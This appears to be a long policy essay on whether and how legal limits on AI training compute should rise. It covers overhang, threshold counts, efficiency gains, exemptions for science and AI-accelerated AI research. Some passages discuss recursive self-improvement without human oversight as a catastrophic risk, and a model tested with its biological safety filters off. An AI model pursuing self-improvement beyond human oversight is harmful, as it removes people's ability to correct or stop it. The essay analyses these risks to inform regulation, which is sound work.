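The written limit grows a hundredfold over the decade and better methods add a gain of 3^10, or about 59,000-fold, so effective compute grows about 5.9 million-fold. To hold that growth to 58% a year, the regulator would have to multiply the written limit by 1.58 ÷ 3, or about 0.53, every year, a cut of about 47%. By the tenth year, a single H100 would use up the whole allowance in under three minutes.

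Runs this small probably would not become three times as efficient each year for a decade. At 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small models imply, effective compute would grow about 5,800-fold over the decade, still 58 times as much as the schedule seems to allow. If efficiency rose at that slower rate, a regulator who wanted effective compute to grow 58% a year could raise the written limit by about 6% a year.

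Raising the limit over time therefore loosens it in two ways, because developers can use more compute and each FLOP achieves more. Only restraint on research removes the second effect. If a research ban like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty worked perfectly, a schedule that raised the limit from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP would loosen it only a hundredfold.

A government without a research ban could instead write its schedule in effective compute and convert it to raw FLOP each year. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Nobody has agreed which measure of performance it should refer to or when in a model's life to measure it, and outsiders lack the access to check a company's figure. A schedule in effective compute would therefore be more meaningful than one in raw FLOP, which is misleading, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it.

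### Overhang

The main safety argument for letting a limit rise is that it reduces overhang, the unused capacity that builds up while developers are held below what they could otherwise use. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the worry with a worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can train with far more compute than before, and AI abilities leap. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would in this way make it more likely that one or a few AIs rapidly pull ahead and concentrate immense power in their hands. A steadily rising limit lets developers use the added capacity gradually.

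According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the leap happens only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. If the limit holds, the capacity that accumulates behind it doesn't matter. Developers also probably won't catch up completely, because a team learns from each run, and a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same people had done one of 10^27 the year before. AI Impacts still suggests raising the ceiling gradually rather than letting it expire.

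Estimates of the leap after a pause vary widely. A commenter on the 2023 essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that a three-year pause would make the next big run 32,000 times larger in effect, with a factor of 64 from better chips, 64 from better methods and 8 from bigger budgets. The figure for chips is far too high. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew 2.8 times in three years. If methods improve threefold a year and budgets still grow eightfold, the total is about 600. That would still be a very large jump. Developers would have made most of those gains without a pause, but the pause makes them arrive all at once.

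The essay itself replies that a pause would also slow the growth of the overhang, because chip companies would spend less on research and new factories, investors would put less money into AI, and fewer people would enter the field. Even then, developers would need time to use what had built up. If the last stretch before superintelligence would normally take a couple of years, an overhang would leave safety researchers with less time only if it let developers finish that stretch in a few months.

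Several commenters answered that no realistic pause would stop that much. A cap on the largest training runs would leave people free to keep improving methods and buying chips to run the models they already have. Events since then support the commenters, because a training cap would not have stopped the rapid growth in capacity for running agents, or the better algorithms that Kaplan credits with most of Anthropic's recent gains.

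Heninger finds no historical examples of overhang in other technologies. AI Impacts doubts that a good analogue exists, since it would have to be a technology with a steadily growing input that an outside force held back for a while. If such cases are rare, we can infer little about AI from the lack of examples.

Restraining whatever accumulates would address the overhang problem more directly. Limits on research stop better methods from piling up, and limits on chipmaking do the same for hardware. One commenter preferred delaying chip factories because five lost years on a factory can't be made up as quickly as lost work on software. With both kinds of restriction in place, a compute limit could stay the same for years without building up the potential for a large jump.

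A dispute about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* shows the danger of restraining software but not compute. In that scenario, published in 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world went on building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

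The scenario's answer is to ensure that nobody can keep the compute. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival country could easily threaten them. Under this plan, both sides would destroy their machines if the deal collapsed. The plan would therefore depend heavily on two governments destroying some of their most valuable assets in the middle of a crisis. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building the data centres is a good idea only if this arrangement is reliable.

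The same authors give a political reason for planning a rise. They expect a complete and permanent pause to collapse within years or decades, as the START nuclear treaties did after thirty years. They also think a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed, so they would rather resume early under good conditions than late in a chaotic race. This is a better argument for a schedule than overhang alone, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the size of the jump. A schedule also gives governments less reason to break their limits, because they know when those limits will rise.

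An older, more extreme version of the overhang argument recommends advancing AI as fast as possible so that the best models always need most of the world's hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this suicidal because a solution to alignment is too far away. That objection is much weaker against a schedule slower than the existing trend.

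But if the limits are very low, raising them slowly barely reduces the overhang. OpenAI already has the chips to train GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training compute is more than nine million times the hypothetical starting limit of 10^20 FLOP. After ten years of scheduled rises to 10^22, it would still be 94,000 times the limit, even if nobody had built more chips or improved their methods. If the rule collapsed then, the rises would have done almost nothing to reduce the sudden jump in training compute. A schedule meant mainly to reduce overhang would have to start far higher or rise far faster.

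### More models above a fixed line

A fixed limit becomes more burdensome as more models pass it, even without sudden jumps. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (a 90% interval), up from about 24 at the end of 2024. It forecasts that between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26 FLOP.

They began with all the compute used for AI and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend in training compute (6.3-fold). They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The largest model each year got a share of that training compute, usually between 5% and 50%. To divide training compute among models of different sizes, they followed the pattern of 2017 to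 2023, when each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. They then drew models at random from each size band until the compute ran out, and repeated the whole exercise a thousand times. Their median results were:

| End of year | All models above 10^25 FLOP | All models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
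| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

Each year adds more models than the year before. When Kumar and Manning applied the method to the years 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within the 90% interval, but this was an easy test because the intervals are wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the actual number was 54.

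Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and reaches a similar result. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 (61 in the low case, 528 in the high case). Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, such as those with many citations or users, so they undercount smaller ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and classed only 156 of them as notable. The forecasts are almost useless for limits between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, where the true numbers would be far higher because a single thesis could produce several models that nobody else ever hears of.

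Near the frontier, the forecasts may instead prove too high, because they assume that training runs will keep growing. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that at least one leading developer has had less need for bigger runs than expected. Regulators would then have fewer models to assess, but only because capable models fell below the threshold.

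Officials who can assess thirty models properly may do a poor job on 165. Start-ups also bear costs, which is essentially Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10^25. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a rule with no compute filter would kill many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk. As frontier models use more compute, a fixed threshold filters out less and less, and the rule moves closer to that outcome.

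The objection is that an increase in the number of models above the threshold doesn't show that those models are harmless. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP were worth checking when there were 23 of them, they are still worth checking when there are a hundred more, because some of the new ones will have better methods and less careful owners. Kumar and Manning point out that governments could instead keep these models under the rule, lighten the duties on the less risky ones, and hire more staff. Raising the threshold is the right response when tests have shown that models near it pose little danger, but it is a poor way to deal with a shortage of inspectors.

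They also suggest setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Every three months, for example, a regulator could identify the model trained with the most compute and apply extra reporting duties to any new model that used at least a tenth as much. Under this rule, the median forecasts for the number of new models covered stay at 14 to 16 a year, although the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as the one in the American state laws.

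A stable caseload makes a regulator's budget much easier to plan. But Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance to the frontier. Distance to the frontier is a reasonable basis for requiring reports of new and unfamiliar abilities, but a bad one for requiring safeguards against an ability already known to be dangerous.

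### Cheaper compute and the efficiency dilemma

More developers would cross a fixed line even if nobody trained larger models than today's, because compute keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues separate this from the effect of better methods with a simple formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training, f_h converts money into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

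If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a threshold has to rise by about 41% a year, or 0.15 OOMs, to keep the cost of reaching it constant. Nardo's schedule is slightly faster, so a run at the limit would gradually become more expensive. This would do little for people under a very low limit. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a run at the hypothetical limit would cost about $70 at the start and $220 ten years later, so hobbyists would still reach it.

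Raising a threshold because chips are cheaper still means accepting more risk to save work. Cheaper chips may even justify more oversight, because Pilz and colleagues expect accidents and misuse to become more likely as more people can train dangerous models.

Better methods create a sharper conflict, which Heim and Koessler describe as a possible regulatory dilemma. A given ability takes less compute each year, so a regulator who wants to keep covering models with that ability has to lower the threshold. But more start-ups and academics can also reach that ability each year, so lowering the threshold puts the burden on developers who are less and less able to bear it, which is an argument for raising it instead. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and about $7 million in chips, and assumes that methods improve threefold a year and the price of computing halves every two years.

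| | Start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that holds ability constant | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Chip cost of reaching it | $7 million | $390,000 | $22,000 |
| Threshold that holds cost constant | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Effective compute it permits | 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

After four years the two thresholds are more than 300 times apart, so no single number can keep track of both the same ability and the same kind of company. If the regulator keeps watching the same ability, it will end up supervising university departments. If it keeps watching the same kind of company, it will let through models far more capable than the ones it first worried about.

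Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford an ability that used to be expensive (the "access effect"), and the biggest spenders can reach abilities that nobody had before (the "performance effect"). New dangers therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few rich companies and spread to everyone else later. A rising threshold keeps regulators' attention on the few developers who are likely to meet a new danger first, but it doesn't help with the spread. A falling threshold could cover developers who reach the danger later, but after a few years it would cover so many people that enforcement might well fail. A rising threshold for testing and reporting at the frontier, with a separate fixed or falling one for specific known dangers, would work better than a single threshold for both purposes.

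A very low limit on training compute would remove the reassurance that leading companies reach new abilities first. If nobody may train with more than 10^22 FLOP, the biggest company and a student with $7,000 can both train at the limit. Large companies would still have better methods and data, but they could no longer use their money to reach a new ability well before everyone else. AI Impacts notes a similar side effect of any cap on training compute, that the leading laboratories lose their lead. Under such a low limit, each scheduled rise would make a new level of ability available to thousands of people on the same day, without a period when only a few closely watched developers had it.

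### Time to adapt

The remaining argument for a rising limit is that people can learn to live with more capable models. Nardo thought that society and the economy need five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so going faster than the target would bring little benefit. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold needs to fall no faster than methods improve. If institutions get better at handling attacks and failures, or if models turn out to help defenders more than attackers, a model of a given ability poses less risk. The threshold can then fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise.

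They also expect a precautionary threshold to rise as knowledge improves. Regulators set such a threshold because models above it might be dangerous, and evaluations should gradually show which ones are not. This is the best reason to raise a limit, since it depends on evidence about the models themselves. It is a much weaker reason to relax a ban, which leaves no models to test.

Pilz and colleagues stress the importance of using the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. In fields such as biotechnology, even a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one, so they want governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of dangerous abilities.

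A limit that rises every January will rise even if hospitals haven't used the time to stockpile vaccines and companies haven't patched their software. One of Nardo's commenters would have preferred a moratorium that lasted until researchers had made measurable progress in understanding AI. Officials could combine the two approaches by publishing the earliest date for each increase and allowing it only after a review of defences. Developers would then lose some of the certainty that makes schedules attractive to them.

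A constant rate of increase also spreads the delay evenly. Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year takes two years to cover a factor of ten and Nardo's target takes five, so every factor of ten gets three extra years, whether or not the models in that range are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) makes a related criticism of rules that hold the share of compute for AI research at a constant percentage. Such rules gain most of their time at fairly low levels of ability, but time is worth most near the end, when moving too quickly is riskier and more capable models can help with safety research. By that reasoning, a schedule should raise the limit quickly through levels that people understand well, then very slowly as it approaches the levels they fear. The limit would go from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in months, not ten years, unless better methods had already made runs of that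 size dangerous.

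## Whether faster science is a reason to raise the limit

Another argument for a higher limit starts from what the limit costs. If AI now speeds up science and makes countries richer, a low limit loses more with every year it stays in place. The argument needs three premises:

1. AI already speeds up science and brings economic gains.
2. Further gains need models trained with more compute than the limit allows.
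3. The added risk is smaller than the added benefit, or safeguards have kept pace.

If all three hold, the limit should rise.

The argument for raising limits applies only to limits that stop people from training models, and no government had such a limit in December 2026. Raising the thresholds in Europe and the American states would save developers some paperwork, but it wouldn't legalize any models, because none are banned. The argument matters for bans like the one MIRI's draft treaty sets at 10^24 FLOP, and for bans at lower thresholds.

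### What AI has added so far

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

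On 1 September, OpenAI started some groups of AI agents on proving that flows always stay smooth and others on proving that they don't. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents had the answer 88 hours after the launch. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The controversy is about whether OpenAI benefited from two mathematicians' unpublished work, not whether the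 proof is right.

Biology has produced more results, but they are less final. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests of small proteins designed to bind to five targets, a common early step towards a drug. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models filled in the amino-acid sequences and chose the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 bound (10.9%), with at least one success for every target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments. In a second round, OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of 182 new sequences bound. This task is easier because it starts from a protein that already works. Anthropic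 had announced in August that proteins designed by its Claude models bound to 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

These results support the first premise more firmly for mathematics than for medicine. The proof is finished, but researchers still have to test whether a protein that binds to its target works in cells, animals and people, and a better model can't remove most of the time those tests take.

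The economic evidence is weaker. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the surge in data-centre investment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because Furman assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the effect was about 0.6%. Both figures measure spending, and building data centres would raise GDP for a while even if the AI models they run were useless. The simulation leaves out productivity gains, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

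Federal Reserve staff economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far, and they think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adjusts the headline figures for the business cycle in two ways, and the apparent technology boom disappears both times. But official statistics do miss some benefits. RAND points out that GDP largely omits free digital services, including chatbots.

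Small gains today don't rule out large ones later. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), Furman favours a forecast that US productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. If so, a year's delay would leave output about 1% lower than it would otherwise be. Furman's figures imply a US economy of roughly $34 trillion, so the loss would be about $340 billion a year. But a training limit causes that loss only if the gains depend on models the limit forbids.

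### Which gains a training limit would block

Developers can get more science out of AI by training larger general models, running existing models for longer, or training small models for a single field. A limit on training compute affects each differently.

| Source of the gain | Example | Ban at 10^20 FLOP | Ban at 10^22 FLOP | Ban at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger general models | The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | Blocked | Blocked | Almost certainly blocked |
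| More inference on existing models | GPT-5 directing an automated laboratory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Small specialised models | A new protein model like ESM2-150M | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The Navier–Stokes proof is the best evidence for the second premise. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and moved the agents to a further-trained version during the week. It hasn't disclosed the model's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-6 Astra took hundreds of times more than 10^24 FLOP. Raising a ban from 10^20 to 10^22, or even to 10^24, would therefore probably not have made this proof possible. Anyone who wants more results like this has to argue for a limit near today's frontier or for no limit.

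It is also unclear how much the extra training mattered. OpenAI's announcement doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on the same problem with the same number of agents, and the amount of inference was very large. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP to write 130 billion tokens, not counting the compute used for reading. That is more than twice the training allowance in the last year of the hypothetical schedule from 10^20 to 10^22, and none of this inference would count toward a training limit.

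Inference on older models has produced useful science too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 proposed experiments, an automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. OpenAI thinks progress in much of biology is limited by the number of rounds of experiments, which depends more on laboratories than on training compute.

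Wider adoption of existing models leaves even more room for economic gains. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman told 冯 that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to benefit, and that people would still be using only a small part of existing models' ability if the models never improved again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise predicts major changes even if abilities froze at their 2026 level. A ban on new training that left existing models in use would therefore reduce productivity growth only slightly in the first few years, and much less than a ban on possession and use, like Miotti's, would.

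Small specialised models are the strongest case for raising a very low limit. Latent Labs' *Latent-X* (2025) reports that over 90% of the ring-shaped peptides it designed for each target bound to it, with only 30 to 100 designs tested per target. NVIDIA reports that its model Proteina-Complexa produced hits on 115 of 127 targets. These rates don't prove that specialised models are better than OpenAI's, because the molecules and targets differ. They do show that a protein laboratory can get good results without a frontier language model. A limit of 10^20 FLOP would forbid new protein models even as small as ESM2-150M, while a limit of 10^22 would allow them.

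That advantage may not last. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, but 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the test's requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. If laboratory work confirms the result, the second premise will be stronger for biology, and a limit that exempts only small models will hold back more scientific progress.

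### Exempting a field instead

If most of the benefit a limit would block comes from specialised models, a government could exempt those models, as MIRI's treaty would allow, and keep the general limit unchanged. An exemption adds less risk than a higher general limit, because raising a ban's threshold from 10^22 to 10^24 to allow protein models would also legalise new language models that can write software and help with AI research.

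Weather forecasting is the easiest field to exempt, because a model that turns measurements of the atmosphere into a forecast can't do much else. Under a general ban at 10^20 FLOP, an exemption up to 3 × 10^22 would leave room to improve on GraphCast and avoid arguments over whether GraphCast took slightly more or less than 10^22.

Biology is harder because the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model with its biological safety filters turned off. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had tried before on three of the four knowledge tests relevant to misuse. It also excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. A medical exemption that covered a model like this would also exempt its ability to help with a weapon.

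A model's training data and possible outputs are therefore a better basis for an exemption than its stated purpose. A regulator could exempt models that train only on listed scientific data and produce only structures, sequences or forecasts, while still capping their training compute and requiring a test for dangerous uses before release. Some models would still be hard to classify. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro for protein engineering, and researchers prompt it for sequences with particular properties, much as they would prompt a chatbot. Officials would have to decide whether such a model is a language model or a laboratory tool, and a company that wanted to train a language model would have a reason to present it as a laboratory tool.

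An exemption for mathematics couldn't have helped with Navier–Stokes either. OpenAI used a general model that happened to be extremely good at mathematics rather than training a narrow mathematical one, so the exemption would have had to cover everything else the model could do.

### AI research gets faster too

AI research is also a science, and the third premise has to account for what happens when it speeds up. If research runs s times as fast, one year contains s years of progress at the old rate, and g, the yearly gain from better methods, becomes

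g_new = g^s

If g is 3 and research runs twice as fast, g rises to 9, not 6. A limit that holds ability constant then has to fall ninefold every year, dropping from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP in 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

| Speed of research (s) | New g, starting from 3 | Time for the limit to fall from 10^22 to 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 9 | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 27 | 1.4 years |

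The current pace of research is disputed. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work to produce this estimate, and people still supervised the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will check this and other metrics from inside the company.

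AI's share of research work is different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

Other figures from Anthropic are more dramatic. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and the true gain behind the second was probably somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives one reason. If research needs coding and other work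 in fixed proportions, and the other work takes up half the time, even instant coding can at most double output.

Doubling everyone's speed also doesn't double the rate of progress, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. These estimates differ so much that a regulator can't determine g from a staff survey.

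METR tried to measure progress more directly, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

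That last finding makes the effect on g larger than it first appears. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, g is 3, and the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If the index starts to rise twice as fast, effective compute must be growing 144-fold a year. Training compute still contributes only a factor of four, so g must be 36. If the index instead rises 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure for all developers, g is about 8. If the index rises twice as fast but training compute isn't growing, g is 9, as in the simple example.

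These values of g apply at the frontier, and small runs may gain less. If methods for small runs had been improving only 1.5-fold a year, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply, doubling the pace would raise that to 2.25-fold. A limit would then take 5.7 years to fall from 10^22 to 10^20, instead of 11.4. Distillation from stronger models could shorten that time further.

The general ability that makes a model useful to mathematicians also makes it useful to AI researchers. A government that raised its limit to get more science would probably also get a higher g, and the new limit would loosen faster than the old one. Keeping the current limit doesn't avoid the problem, because people can use existing models to improve methods.

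Faster research could also improve safeguards, which would support the third premise. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

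In cybersecurity, defenders are behind. Anthropic reports that a programme to secure important software with Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in its first weeks, and that the hard part is now fixing them quickly enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* considers whether safety research and defensive abilities would keep pace with dangerous ones if AI research became automated, and concludes that nobody knows yet. On present evidence, it is plausible that safeguards have kept pace for some uses, but this is unproven for the most dangerous ones.

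### What could trigger a change

Nobody can establish in advance whether the premises are true, so a rule could make the limit depend on evidence as it arrives. The possible triggers for changing the limit differ in what they would be evidence of and in how easily someone could manipulate them.

| Trigger | What it would show | When the evidence arrives | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific output | Existing models help researchers | Days for a proof, years for a medicine | Developers, who choose what to attempt and announce |
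| Productivity | Firms produce more per hour, for whatever reason | Months for a first figure, years for a trend | Anyone who picks a favourable adjustment |
| Job losses | Employers need fewer people | Months, after people have lost work | Employers, who can blame AI for other cuts |
| Capability tests | What a particular model can do | During training or soon afterwards | Developers, who can prepare for tests or withhold results |
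| Proof of safeguards | A developer can control a given level of ability | Before a rise, if the rule requires it | The developer that writes the proof |

Scientific output would be a poor basis for raising the limit. It measures the benefits of models that are already legal, and a company that wants a higher limit could try to influence the decision by spending a few million dollars on a famous problem. Counting papers would be worse, since language models can write them. A licensing authority could test the second premise directly by allowing a few supervised runs above the limit and comparing the new models with existing ones given the same amount of inference. If the existing models did nearly as well, there would be little reason to raise the limit for everybody.

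Productivity statistics are harder for one company to manipulate, but they don't separate AI's effect from other causes. Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to American productivity growth in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from any "AI miracle". Because specialists disagree this much about the past, lobbyists would argue endlessly over adjustments to a legal limit tied to these statistics.

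Job losses would be a reason to lower the limit for somebody who wants to protect employment, though somebody who wants growth might read the same losses as proof that AI is useful. The data are also unreliable. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on the labour market, and Mihov thinks technology companies blame AI for layoffs that really result from hiring too many people during the pandemic. In any case, a training limit would do little to protect jobs that existing models can do.

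Capability tests give the earliest warning of danger, so they are a good trigger for lowering a limit. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tests could measure. If a model passes even the hardest test, a regulator can't tell how much more it can do.

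Proof of safeguards is the only trigger in the table that bears directly on the third premise. Anthropic's experience shows both the value and the weakness of this trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

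The public sees even less than the evaluators. Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. That reason may well be sincere, but a limit tied to such evidence would need officials with the legal right to see it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

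A sensible rule would require different evidence for raising the limit than for lowering it. Officials could lower it quickly and provisionally after a failed capability test, but to raise it they would need proof of safeguards and some sign that existing or exempt models can't provide the same benefits. A mistaken cut would delay work until officials reversed it, but they could not undo the effects of a mistaken rise once a dangerous model had been trained and copied.

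### Delay and irreversible harm

People who stress the harm of delay object to that asymmetry. Compton (2026), in *AI could unleash 'single greatest productivity revolution' if Washington avoids overreach*, reports that Stephen Moore, co-founder of the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, calls AI the "single greatest productivity revolution" in American history and warns Washington against overreach. As a description of the economy so far, his claim goes well beyond what Furman or the Federal Reserve's economists can find in the data. A better argument is that the harm from delay can also be irreversible. If a limit delays a treatment by five years, the patients who die in those years never get it. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that a threshold set too low would forgo a huge amount of value, and says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without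 substantially increasing catastrophic risk.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts far more weight on the risk. Mowshowitz takes METR's results to mean that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, could begin within a year, and thinks it would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly. Some developers hold a milder version of this view. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, recursive self-improvement without human oversight is something "we must avoid". The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that institutions and alignment research can catch up.

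A rough calculation can compare the economic gain from raising a limit with the added risk of catastrophe. Suppose raising the limit brings the $340 billion implied by Furman's forecast forward by a year, and the catastrophe would end American economic output, valued at 20 years of GDP, or $680 trillion. The gain would then justify an added risk of at most one in 2,000. If only a tenth of the gain depends on models above the limit, the maximum falls to one in 20,000. The calculation leaves out lives saved by faster science or lost in a catastrophe, as well as all effects on people outside the United States.

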